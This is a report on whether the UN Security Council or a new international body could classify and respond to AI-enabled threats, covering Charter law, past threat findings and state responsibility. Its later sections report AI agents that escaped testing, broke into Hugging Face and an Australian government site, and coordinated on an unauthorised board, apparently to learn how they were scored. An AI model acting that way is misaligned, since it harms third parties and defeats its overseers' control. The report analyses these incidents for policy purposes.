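# International bodies with power to respond to AI-enabled threats: who decides what counts as a threat, and within what limits

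## What does it mean to give an international body power over AI threats?

No international body has the power to declare an AI activity a threat to other states and order a response. The United Nations has a scientific panel that studies AI and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, and its general powers may well cover some AI cases, but nobody designed it with AI in mind.

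At the end of 2026, a dedicated international power over AI threats existed only in drafts and proposals, and governments were still urging one another to start work. In September, twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by calling on states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety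 Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 1 December, ministers in Brussels called for the launch of a global agreement, UA.News reported in *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

### Four separate powers

"Power over AI threats" can mean several things. Suppose an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps without a person approving each one, breaks into a hospital network in another country. Somebody has to establish which system did it, who was running it and what it affected (fact-finding), and somebody has to decide whether those facts amount to a "threat" in the legal sense (classification). Somebody must then choose a response, which might be a warning, an inspection, sanctions or an order to shut the system down, and somebody must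 carry it out.

Different bodies can hold the four powers. In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons programmes. Inspectors from the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, were to report any breach. The Council would then meet to decide how to respond. Any force would have to come from member states, since the UN has no army. The American and British ambassadors assured the Council that the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning that a report of a breach would not by itself lead to war. The two countries invaded the following March without a further Council decision. States that have the means to carry out a response can also take over the decision to use it. Even the powers to classify a threat and to choose the response can belong to different bodies. The IAEA's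 governing board can formally find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the Security Council decides on binding sanctions.

Existing AI institutions seem rather modest beside this list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and "not policy-prescriptive" in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which leaves it only general fact-finding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, as Biometric Update reported in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. That statement comes close to a classification, but it did not oblige any state to act.

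The institution in the September statement would go a little further. It would involve fact-finding, through verification, and classification, through capability thresholds, but the only consequence the leaders attached to crossing a threshold is a meeting. The statement creates no agency and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Five days after the statement's launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, pointing to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. According to Biometric Update, it is unresolved whether an international body or national governments would enforce the convention.

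### What the body would have to classify

An AI-enabled threat is a serious danger to other states that arises from the development, use or unauthorised behaviour of an AI system. The term covers four quite different situations.

In the most familiar case, a state uses AI against another state, for example to run a cyber operation or pick targets. Here lawyers at least know to look for an act and a government responsible for it. AI makes both harder to identify. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes decisions to strike that become automated or opaque, and digital infrastructure that obscures who is responsible.

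A private group may also misuse AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November that military uses of AI are within the reach of non-state armed groups. The same is presumably true of some criminals. When the attacker is not a state, a body whose members are all states still has to find a state to address, perhaps the one where the group is based or the one whose company supplied the model.

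Another threat is an AI agent that acts beyond its instructions, even if nobody intended harm. The governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration on AI safety distinguished this from misuse, warning of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. The UN's scientific panel made the same distinction in June 2026, when it warned of catastrophic harm that AI could cause "either on its own or due to malicious users", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. An agent can overstep its instructions badly without reaching that state, while its operator can still switch it off.

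Last, a company or government may be developing a system that would be dangerous once finished, though nothing has gone wrong yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this case. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns against building AI more capable than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI capability before they do harm.

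These situations overlap. All the agent incidents that Biometric Update describes happened during testing, before any customer had the system, so the agents' misconduct was also evidence about a development project. In a paper summarised in the same article, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat environment even before anyone uses it to commit an offence.

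### Why dangerous development is the hardest case

While a dangerous AI system is still in development, it has caused no damage for states to complain of or inspectors to examine. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the Security Council as designed for identifiable actors, attributable conduct and threats that its members can recognise. A large training project may easily have an identifiable actor, since everybody may know which company is behind it, but the company's conduct has not yet hurt anyone.

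The evidence is therefore a forecast. The body would have to accept that the finished system will have a certain capability, that somebody (or the system itself) will use it to do serious harm, and that the developer's safeguards will fail. Experts can agree on every test result to date and still disagree on any of these points. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged this difficulty when they attributed part of the risk to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so find hard to predict.

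The Institute for Security and Technology proposes borrowing "indications and warning" from intelligence work, a method in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an event and then watch for them. This would make the forecasts less arbitrary, but a government whose leading AI company faced a shutdown would surely point out that they were still not facts. If the body stops a project and no catastrophe follows, its defenders will say that the order worked and its critics will say that there was never any danger. Whatever the forecasting method, it may be impossible to show which of them is right.

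Letting the body act only after harm has occurred is risky because some harm may be irreversible. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once they leave the developer's control. The MIRI draft is based on a much stronger premise, that the harm could include human extinction. Anyone who accepts that premise cannot sensibly require the body to wait for harm, but whether to accept it is a large part of the argument over such a body.

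### Rules, standards and the room to decide

A treaty or resolution that creates an international body gives it a mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. Within that mandate, bodies have varying degrees of discretion to decide whether and how their powers apply to a case. A determination is a body's formal finding that a situation falls in a certain class, such as "threat to the peace", which unlocks powers the body could not use before. A body with a grand-sounding mandate can still have little power if it is not allowed to make determinations or if they have no consequences.

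Drafters control discretion largely by choosing between a rule and a standard. A rule sets a fixed limit. The MIRI draft limits the number of calculations used in AI training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and states would verify the limit by tracking AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent treaty proposals, also recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Whoever counts the calculations under such a rule has more or less made the determination too. A standard calls for a judgement, such as whether a system poses a "serious threat", so two honest committees can reach opposite findings from the same facts.

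A rule mostly moves discretion rather than removing it. A compute threshold, for example, uses the number of calculations in a training run as a proxy for a danger that nobody can yet measure directly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to represent the "unknown frontier" of AI, and added that the number should go up if models above it prove to be safe. Somebody then has to decide what counts as safe, which is again a standard. A developer who gets a dangerous capability out of a smaller training run also stays under the threshold. Compute thresholds are little help outside AI development, since they can't show, for example, whether one state's cyber operation against another is a serious threat.

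### The UN Charter

Any new power would have to comply with the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that binds all 193 UN members and prevails over their other treaties. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can also authorise force or impose binding sanctions once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and any one of them can veto a decision on matters of substance by voting against it.

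That determination matters for AI because Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through Chapter VII measures. Training a model in a data centre on one's own soil looks very much like a domestic matter. The Council can therefore intervene inside a state's borders where other UN organs cannot, but two of the states with a veto, the United States and China, are also home to most developers of frontier AI.

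### Two ways to fail

A body with wide discretion could call anything a threat. A national government's order gives some idea of the harm this could do. In June 2026, after reports that users could bypass a safeguard, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update reports that the order raised questions about the evidence behind it and how it could be reviewed. An international body that issued such orders would face the same questions, quite possibly with no court above it to settle them. Some of the damage from overreach would also be less visible, such as security research that is never done because testing requirements are too broad.

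The opposite failure is a body that cannot act in time. *AI on the Agenda*, from the Stimson Center, describes technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form" in the Security Council. The obstacles are also political. The NYU Center on International Cooperation holds that the Council mostly has the machinery it needs to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt it, and that its permanent members do not agree enough even to create a dedicated subsidiary body. Even without a veto, a narrow mandate can prevent a body from acting if the drafters did not list the danger that arises.

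The obvious fix for either failure tends to cause the other. Broad wording covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also covers a rival's harmless project. A veto protects the states that have it from abuse and lets them block action against themselves. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that countries do not trust one another, which is the underlying obstacle. Some governments would rather control the response themselves. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked at the Barbados summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and she said yes. Such a switch would work on a model that Barbados had bought, but not on an agent that someone else was running abroad.

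## How does the Security Council decide what is a threat?

The Security Council decides by vote what counts as a threat. The Charter does not define a threat or set a standard of evidence, and members hold no separate hearing before considering sanctions. The finding is usually a single sentence in a draft resolution, and members vote on it together with the measures that depend on it.

### From a complaint to a binding order

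Any UN member or the General Assembly can bring a situation to the Council's attention. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General do the same for any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. Secretaries-General have seldom invoked it. Dag Hammarskjöld did so in July 1960, when the newly independent Congo was breaking up and Belgian troops had moved in, and UN peacekeepers arrived within days. António Guterres did so in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed, which demanded a ceasefire.

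Under Article 27, nine of the fifteen members can put an item on the agenda, and no veto applies to such procedural votes. Decisions on substance also need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them. From its earliest years the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it. Article 27 also requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement. That duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a finding about its own conduct.

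The determination comes under Article 39. Whichever of the three findings the Council makes (threat, breach or aggression), it gains the same powers.

The Security Council can start with provisional measures under Article 40, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse without affecting the parties' legal claims. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, gives ceasefires, troop withdrawals and access for humanitarian aid as typical examples. Article 41 covers all other measures short of force. The Council has mostly used it for sanctions, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and travel bans, which can target states, groups or individuals. The Council also used Article 41 to create the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

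Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that milder measures have failed or would fail, so it need not try sanctions first. The drafters expected states to sign agreements to provide the Council with troops. No state ever did, so the Council can only authorise willing governments to act.

Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. When the Council "decides" that states shall do something, they must do it, but when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to act, it is usually only making a recommendation. A resolution can therefore find that a threat exists without requiring any government to act.

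### Why the drafters left the term open

The great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 to plan the United Nations, before most countries had a say. They agreed not to define a threat to peace and to let the Council decide case by case, according to *Use of force by the United Nations*. At the founding conference in San Francisco the following year, Bolivia and the Philippines proposed lists of acts that would count as aggression, but the committee responsible rejected them. Its rapporteur, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, recorded that methods of war were changing too quickly for any list to be complete, and that an aggressor would exploit whatever it left out. He also recorded the concern that the Council might have to act too soon if the listed acts triggered a response automatically. These arguments were about aggression, but the committee also left the Council to decide what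 counted as a threat to the peace or a breach of the peace.

The delegates also remembered the League of Nations, whose council could only recommend military action. China's representative recalled how powerless the League had been when Japan seized Manchuria. When New Zealand proposed giving the General Assembly a share in enforcement decisions, a committee rejected the idea by 22 votes to 4.

The delegates who drafted the Charter seem to have expected the Council to use this freedom fairly narrowly. The legal scholar Thomas Franck, whom Borlini quotes in *The Security Council and Non-State Domestic Actors*, concluded from the drafting history that they had not intended to give the UN a role in civil wars. They were thinking of governments that invade their neighbours. But the words they chose were not limited to invasions, so later members of the Council could go further without amending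 the Charter.

Al-Jbori (2026) argues in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that this flexibility now causes strain, because the Council's findings depend in practice on what its five veto-holding members want. This is hard to dispute, but it was just as true in 1945. The great powers could accept an open-ended term because each could block its use.

Lawyers have struggled to find a definition behind the Council's practice. The French jurist Jean Combacau described a threat to the peace as, in effect, any situation that the body imposing sanctions declares to be one. Borlini considers the Council's discretion "almost unlimited" and sees only one conceivable limit, the belief of states in general. De la Serna Galván is stricter, arguing that the Council must interpret the term by the ordinary rules for reading treaties and in line with the Charter's purposes. Some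 judges have also looked for firmer limits, but none of them has a regular power to strike down a finding.

### How the category widened

Six resolutions mark most of the distance between the invasions of 1945 and the present meaning of the term.

| Resolution | What the Council found to be a threat | Votes for, against, abstaining | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 (1966) | The situation in Southern Rhodesia | 11, 0, 4 | Binding bans on supplying oil and arms and on buying major exports |
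| 418 (1977) | South Africa's acquisition of arms | 15, 0, 0 | Binding arms embargo |
| 748 (1992) | Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and to cooperate over two airliner bombings | 10, 0, 5 | Binding bans on flights and arms, smaller embassies |
| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism | 15, 0, 0 | Duty of all states to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze assets |
| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 15, 0, 0 | Duty of all states to pass laws keeping such weapons from non-state groups |
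| 2177 (2014) | The Ebola outbreak in West Africa | 15, 0, 0 | Appeals for aid and open borders, with no binding order |

Southern Rhodesia was a British colony whose white-minority government declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. No foreign army was involved, and the Council could easily have treated the matter as internal. Newly independent African and Asian states campaigned for the UN to treat white-minority rule in southern Africa as a question of peace and security. Borlini notes that the General Assembly did so before the Council. Britain asked for the sanctions, which removed the obvious objection that they interfered in an internal matter. France abstained because it thought the affair was Britain's business, and the Soviet Union because it thought the measures too weak. The Council extended the ban to nearly all trade in 1968 and lifted it in 1979, when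 a settlement was in place. Although the ban was binding, South Africa traded with the colony throughout.

The Council rarely found threats to peace during the Cold War. In January 1992 it held its first meeting of heads of state and government, and its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace. Two months later the Council imposed sanctions on Libya, whose agents investigators had linked to the bombings of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989. The threat it identified was Libya's continuing failure to show that it had given up terrorism and to respond to requests for cooperation, which included handing over the Lockerbie suspects. A government's refusal to act was now enough for the Council to find a threat, and it did not have to rely on the bombings themselves, which were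 years in the past. China and four other members abstained from the vote. The Council suspended the sanctions in 1999, after Libya surrendered the two suspects.

Over the same years the Council applied the term to civil wars, refugee flows and attacks on civilians. Its resolutions usually mentioned effects on neighbouring countries, in keeping with the Charter's wording about international peace. Borlini finds these references to neighbouring countries "hardly convincing" and thinks the Council acted mainly for humanitarian reasons. If he is right, the international element had become something of a formality.

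Until 2001, the Council's finding of a threat nearly always centred on a particular country. In Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the Council treated a whole type of conduct, terrorism, as a threat wherever and whenever it occurred. The United Nations guide calls threats of this kind "potential or generic threats" and includes the illicit trade in small arms among them. The Council did not define terrorism in the resolution, so governments had to carry out strict new duties against something each could define for itself.

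With Ebola, the Council widened the meaning of a threat in another direction, since nobody had done anything wrong. The outbreak had killed about 2,600 people when the Council met in September 2014. In a resolution co-sponsored by more than 130 states, the Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. But it did not invoke Chapter VII, and only called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions. The finding served mainly to raise the alarm, which may be partly why it was so easy to agree on.

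### When acquiring a technology is the threat

Two of these resolutions come closest to the problem of a dangerous AI project that has not yet harmed anyone. The Council condemned South Africa's past repression and attacks on neighbouring states, but it determined that the threat was the country's acquisition of arms. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, terrorists had never carried out a nuclear attack, so it was acting on a forecast.

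The wording of Resolution 418 was a compromise. African states wanted the Council to declare apartheid itself a threat and to impose wider economic sanctions. On 31 October 1977 the United States, Britain and France vetoed three drafts that would have done so. Four days later all fifteen members accepted the narrower finding about arms. The Council made that finding "having regard to the policies and acts" of the South African government, so it did not treat the same weapons in other hands as a threat. Members also expressed grave concern that South Africa was close to producing nuclear weapons, and they prohibited all cooperation with it on developing them. The resolution was the first to impose mandatory sanctions on a UN member.

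The embargo made South Africa's weapons programme harder and more expensive but did not stop it. The country built up its own arms industry and made six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before the end of apartheid. A ban on supplying a technology may therefore not prevent a determined government from developing it at home.

In Resolution 1540, by contrast, the Council named no country and treated the technology as dangerous whoever acquired it. The Council acted after the discovery that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, had run a network that sold nuclear equipment and designs abroad. Existing treaties mostly restrained states, but the Council was now worried about smugglers and terrorists. The resolution required states to forbid such people to make, acquire or transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials through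 accounting, physical protection and export checks.

Neither resolution affected the arsenals the Council's permanent members already had. "Proliferation" means the spread of weapons to new owners, so the five nuclear powers with a veto could declare it a threat without addressing their own weapons. The forecast was also easier to accept than one about an unfinished AI system would be. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and treaties had long ago identified the weapons that mattered, so the remaining uncertainty was about who might acquire them.

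### Making law without a treaty

Ordinary sanctions concern one crisis, and the Council lifts them when it is satisfied. But Resolutions 1373 and 1540 impose permanent duties on every state. Such duties normally come from treaties, which bind only the governments that ratify them. In September 2001 the UN convention on terrorist financing was not yet in force because too few governments had ratified it. Resolution 1373 made several of its main provisions binding on all UN members at once.

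Critics object that nobody gave the Council the power to legislate. The Charter created it to deal with particular dangers, and most states have no seat on it. During the negotiations on Resolution 1540, India warned that a Council that legislated could upset the balance between it and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Pakistan, which was on the Council at the time, raised similar doubts but voted in favour. General rules are also hard to repeal. Repeal takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto, so a rule may stay in force after most Council members stop supporting it.

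The defenders first argued that the matter was urgent. A new treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify, and it would not have bound the states that stayed out, which might be the ones where smugglers operate. The defenders could also cite the Charter, since Article 41's list of measures is only illustrative and every UN member agreed in Article 25 to be bound by the Council's decisions.

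Their second answer was that states could object. This is a fairly good answer for Resolution 1540, because the Council held an open meeting six days before the vote, and dozens of governments without a seat spoke. The sponsors dropped a reference to interdicting shipments at China's insistence and added a clause protecting states' rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties. The answer is much weaker for Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted without debate at a meeting that lasted a few minutes. Governments still went along with it, and within about two years every UN member had sent at least one report to the committee that monitors it.

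Urgency explains why the Council acted quickly, but not why emergency rules should still apply decades later. Setting the rules to expire on a fixed date unless the Council renewed them would have met much of the objection. The Council nevertheless returned to the practice in 2014, when it required states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, again, as Borlini puts it, "circumventing the time-consuming negotiation" of a new treaty.

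### The climate draft of 2021

On 13 December 2021, Ireland and Niger put to the vote a draft Security Council resolution on climate change and security, co-sponsored by 113 states. It would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's conflict-prevention work and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years. The draft did not declare a threat to the peace under Article 39 or impose sanctions.

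Twelve members voted for the draft, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador argued that the draft turned a scientific and economic matter into a political one and would distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India said that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, in which every country takes part. India had made a similar complaint about Resolution 1540, but it had no seat on the Council then and could only protest.

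The Council probably treated climate change differently from Ebola mainly because the Ebola resolution concerned a temporary emergency and asked little of anyone. Climate change has no end in sight, and dealing with it means changing how the largest economies produce energy, including those of several permanent members. Opponents may well have seen even a request for a report as the first step towards binding demands. The scale of the harm can't explain the difference, since few governments would claim that an Ebola outbreak in three countries was a bigger danger than climate change.

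The four broadest findings in the table, from South Africa's arms to Ebola, were all unanimous. Such agreement has become less common. Only 61% of the resolutions adopted in 2025 had every member's support, according to Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025*. The United Nations counted fewer vetoes that year than in any year since 2021, and fewer drafts failed, possibly because governments had stopped bringing proposals they expected to lose.

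### Counting the findings

Borlini counted 758 Chapter VII resolutions among the 1,857 that the Council adopted from 1990 to 2019, or about 41%. For 1946 to 1989, he takes a figure of 22 from a standard handbook on the Council's procedure, which is about 3% of that period's 646 resolutions. He reviewed the later resolutions by hand and counted those in which the Council either made an explicit determination and then adopted coercive measures, or declared that it was acting under Chapter VII. The Ebola resolution doesn't meet this test.

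The increase is real, but the 758 resolutions cover fewer than 758 threats, because many of them extend a peacekeeping mission or adjust sanctions in a crisis the Council had already dealt with several times.

No comparable count separates the three kinds of finding. *Corpus of Resolutions* (Fobbe, Gasbarri and Ridi, 2024) collects the text of every published resolution up to number 2722 and marks those that contain certain phrases, including "threat to the peace", "breach of the peace" and "aggression". These labels are useful for finding texts, but a resolution can contain a phrase without making the corresponding determination. For example, the preamble of Resolution 418 mentions South Africa's "acts of aggression", but the actual finding is of a threat to "the maintenance of international peace and security", a wording that none of the search phrases matches. A researcher who relied on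 the labels would therefore classify the resolution as a finding of aggression instead of a threat.

The record of the Council's resolutions is very lopsided. The Council has found a breach of the peace in four conflicts: Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982, the war between Iran and Iraq in 1987, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. It has condemned acts of aggression in perhaps a dozen resolutions, nearly all of them between 1976 and 1988 and most of them directed at South Africa, Southern Rhodesia or Israel. It has never based Chapter VII measures on a finding of aggression. Even when Iraq occupied all of Kuwait, the Council used the milder term, "breach of the peace".

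There is little to gain from the harsher one. A finding of aggression gives the Council no power that it would not have after finding a threat, and it accuses a government of a grave breach of international law. An accused state with a friend among the permanent members can expect a veto. A threat, as Borlini points out, need not involve either force or an unlawful act, so members can agree that a situation is dangerous without agreeing on who is to blame. (The General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression in 1974, but it leaves the Council free to decide for itself.)

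The Council still prefers the wider term, "threat", even when it assigns blame. In March 2026 it adopted Resolution 2817 in response to Iranian strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, the Council condemned the strikes, determined that they breached international law, and called them a "serious threat to international peace and security".

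## Could the Security Council act on an AI incident today?

The Security Council could lawfully treat an AI incident as a threat to the peace today without a Charter amendment, but it has never done so. A finding aimed at an American company could pass only if the United States voted for it or abstained, and the United States told the Council in September 2026 that it rejects international control of AI.

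### What the Charter already allows

The Charter's rules on peace and security deal with the effects of conduct and mostly leave open what causes them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) extends this reading to the Council's powers over new technology. Since the Council already treats situations well beyond armed violence as threats, nothing in its practice rules out a threat from a computer program, even one that no government controls.

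The Council could start with Article 34 instead of Article 39. Article 34 lets it investigate any dispute, or any situation "which might lead to international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. Security Council Report, drawing on a 2021 study by the lawyer Talita de Souza Dias, suggests that this could cover a dispute between states over who carried out a cyber operation or how the law classifies it. An investigation would suit an AI incident because much of the evidence is in a company's logs.

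An Article 34 inquiry might also be harder to block. Article 34 belongs to the Charter's rules on peaceful settlement, and a party to a dispute must abstain from votes under those rules. In principle, the United States therefore could not veto an inquiry into its own dispute with, say, Australia. In practice, the Council has seldom enforced this duty, and the United States could reply that there was only a "situation" and no dispute.

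Sanctions and other binding measures would require a finding under Article 39. Article 41 mentions interrupting "other means of communication", and some lawyers read this as a basis for cutting digital connections. The Council could presumably order states to end a group's access to cloud computing. It could also follow the model of Resolution 1540 and require every government to make AI companies report dangerous incidents.

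*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (also titled *Aware but Unwired*), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds the law less settled. It lists five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise, considers AI only unevenly in its work on particular countries, struggles to attribute responsibility, and has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI itself. It also has not worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39. The Center wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to these findings and to the measures that follow from them.

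The Council can act without that clarification, just as it acted on Ebola with no settled doctrine on epidemics. Clarification would mainly help governments outside the Council by showing them which incidents are worth bringing to it. But the permanent members would have to agree on the wording, and they have failed to agree on much weaker texts.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how the existing law would apply. In one, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They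 seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

The other incident became public on 23 September, while the Council was discussing AI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The files belonged to a health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

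In an ordinary cyberattack, investigators may trace the device and still not know who gave the order. Here the facts were easier to establish, at least for Hugging Face, because OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. It is harder to determine whether any state is legally responsible for what they did. An AI agent has no legal personality, so any legal responsibility has to fall on a person, company or government behind it.

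The usual starting point for deciding whether a state is responsible is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of bodies that exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held in 1986 that it was not responsible for their abuses because it had not effectively controlled the operations in question.

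OpenAI ran its evaluation for its own purposes and had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. On the known facts, the United States is not responsible for that break-in, and probably not for the one in Australia either. A state would be responsible if one of its ministries had been running the agents. States are responsible for officials who exceed their orders, and it would be odd if they were not also responsible for software that did the same.

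Security Council Report writes that a state's connection to a cyber operation can consist, at a minimum, of knowing about and tolerating it. This conflates two questions, because tolerating a private attack does not make it an act of the state but may breach a separate duty, known as due diligence, to prevent harm to others from the state's territory.

The classic case is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949 after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that Albania must have known about the mines, partly because it watched the strait so closely, and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. UN members have endorsed a similar norm for cyberspace, but as one of eleven voluntary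 norms. France treats this duty, known as due diligence, as binding in cyberspace, while the United States and Britain doubt that a binding rule exists.

Even if the rule is binding, it is hard to show that the United States broke it. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, four days after the victim made it public. A government can hardly have a duty to stop something that the company running the test has not noticed. The Australian incident came even earlier.

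Each further incident weakens this defence. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI confirmed its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. The US government also watches the companies more closely than its opposition to regulation might suggest. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that the US representative told the Council the government had "engaged frontier labs on testing and evaluation of new model capabilities". This could count against the US, much as Albania's watch on the strait counted against Albania. Due diligence requires reasonable effort and leaves the means to each state, so refusing to pass new AI laws is not a breach in itself. But if a government knows that a certain kind of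 test keeps reaching foreign computers and does nothing, an injured state would have a serious claim.

There also has to be an injured state. Hugging Face is an American company, so the July attack may have been largely a matter between two American firms. Australia has a stronger claim to be an injured state, although its incident was much less dramatic. But international law does not generally forbid spying, and states disagree about whether entering a computer system without damaging it violates sovereignty. France believes it can, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

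### Could these incidents be a threat to the peace?

The Council could skip most of these questions, because it can find a threat where nobody is at fault, as it did over Ebola.

Neither incident would convincingly count as a threat on its own. An agent that reads health statistics does not endanger international peace, and Hugging Face coped with the attack. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", according to The Indian Express. He added that the company had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

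The two cases are more worrying together than separately, because they show that agents from two leading companies have repeatedly got into systems they had no permission to enter. The UN's scientific panel concluded that the Hugging Face incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. The Council has the power to respond by declaring uncontrolled AI agents a general threat, as it did with terrorism in 2001. The evidence so far is much stronger for requiring reporting and investigation than for imposing sanctions, because the case for sanctions depends on what more capable agents might do later.

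### What governments have told the Council

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. In September 2025, South Korea convened the first open debate on AI, a format in which states without a Council seat can also speak. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members differed over whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks. According to the Lexington Institute's summary of his speech, *Kratsios On AI*, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Russia questioned what AI, as a general theme, had to do with the Council's mandate.

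The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France convened it and made the legal case that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that expertise can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. France's argument is strongest where somebody misuses AI to make a weapon, a danger the Council has dealt with before. It offers less support for acting against an AI agent that nobody told to do harm.

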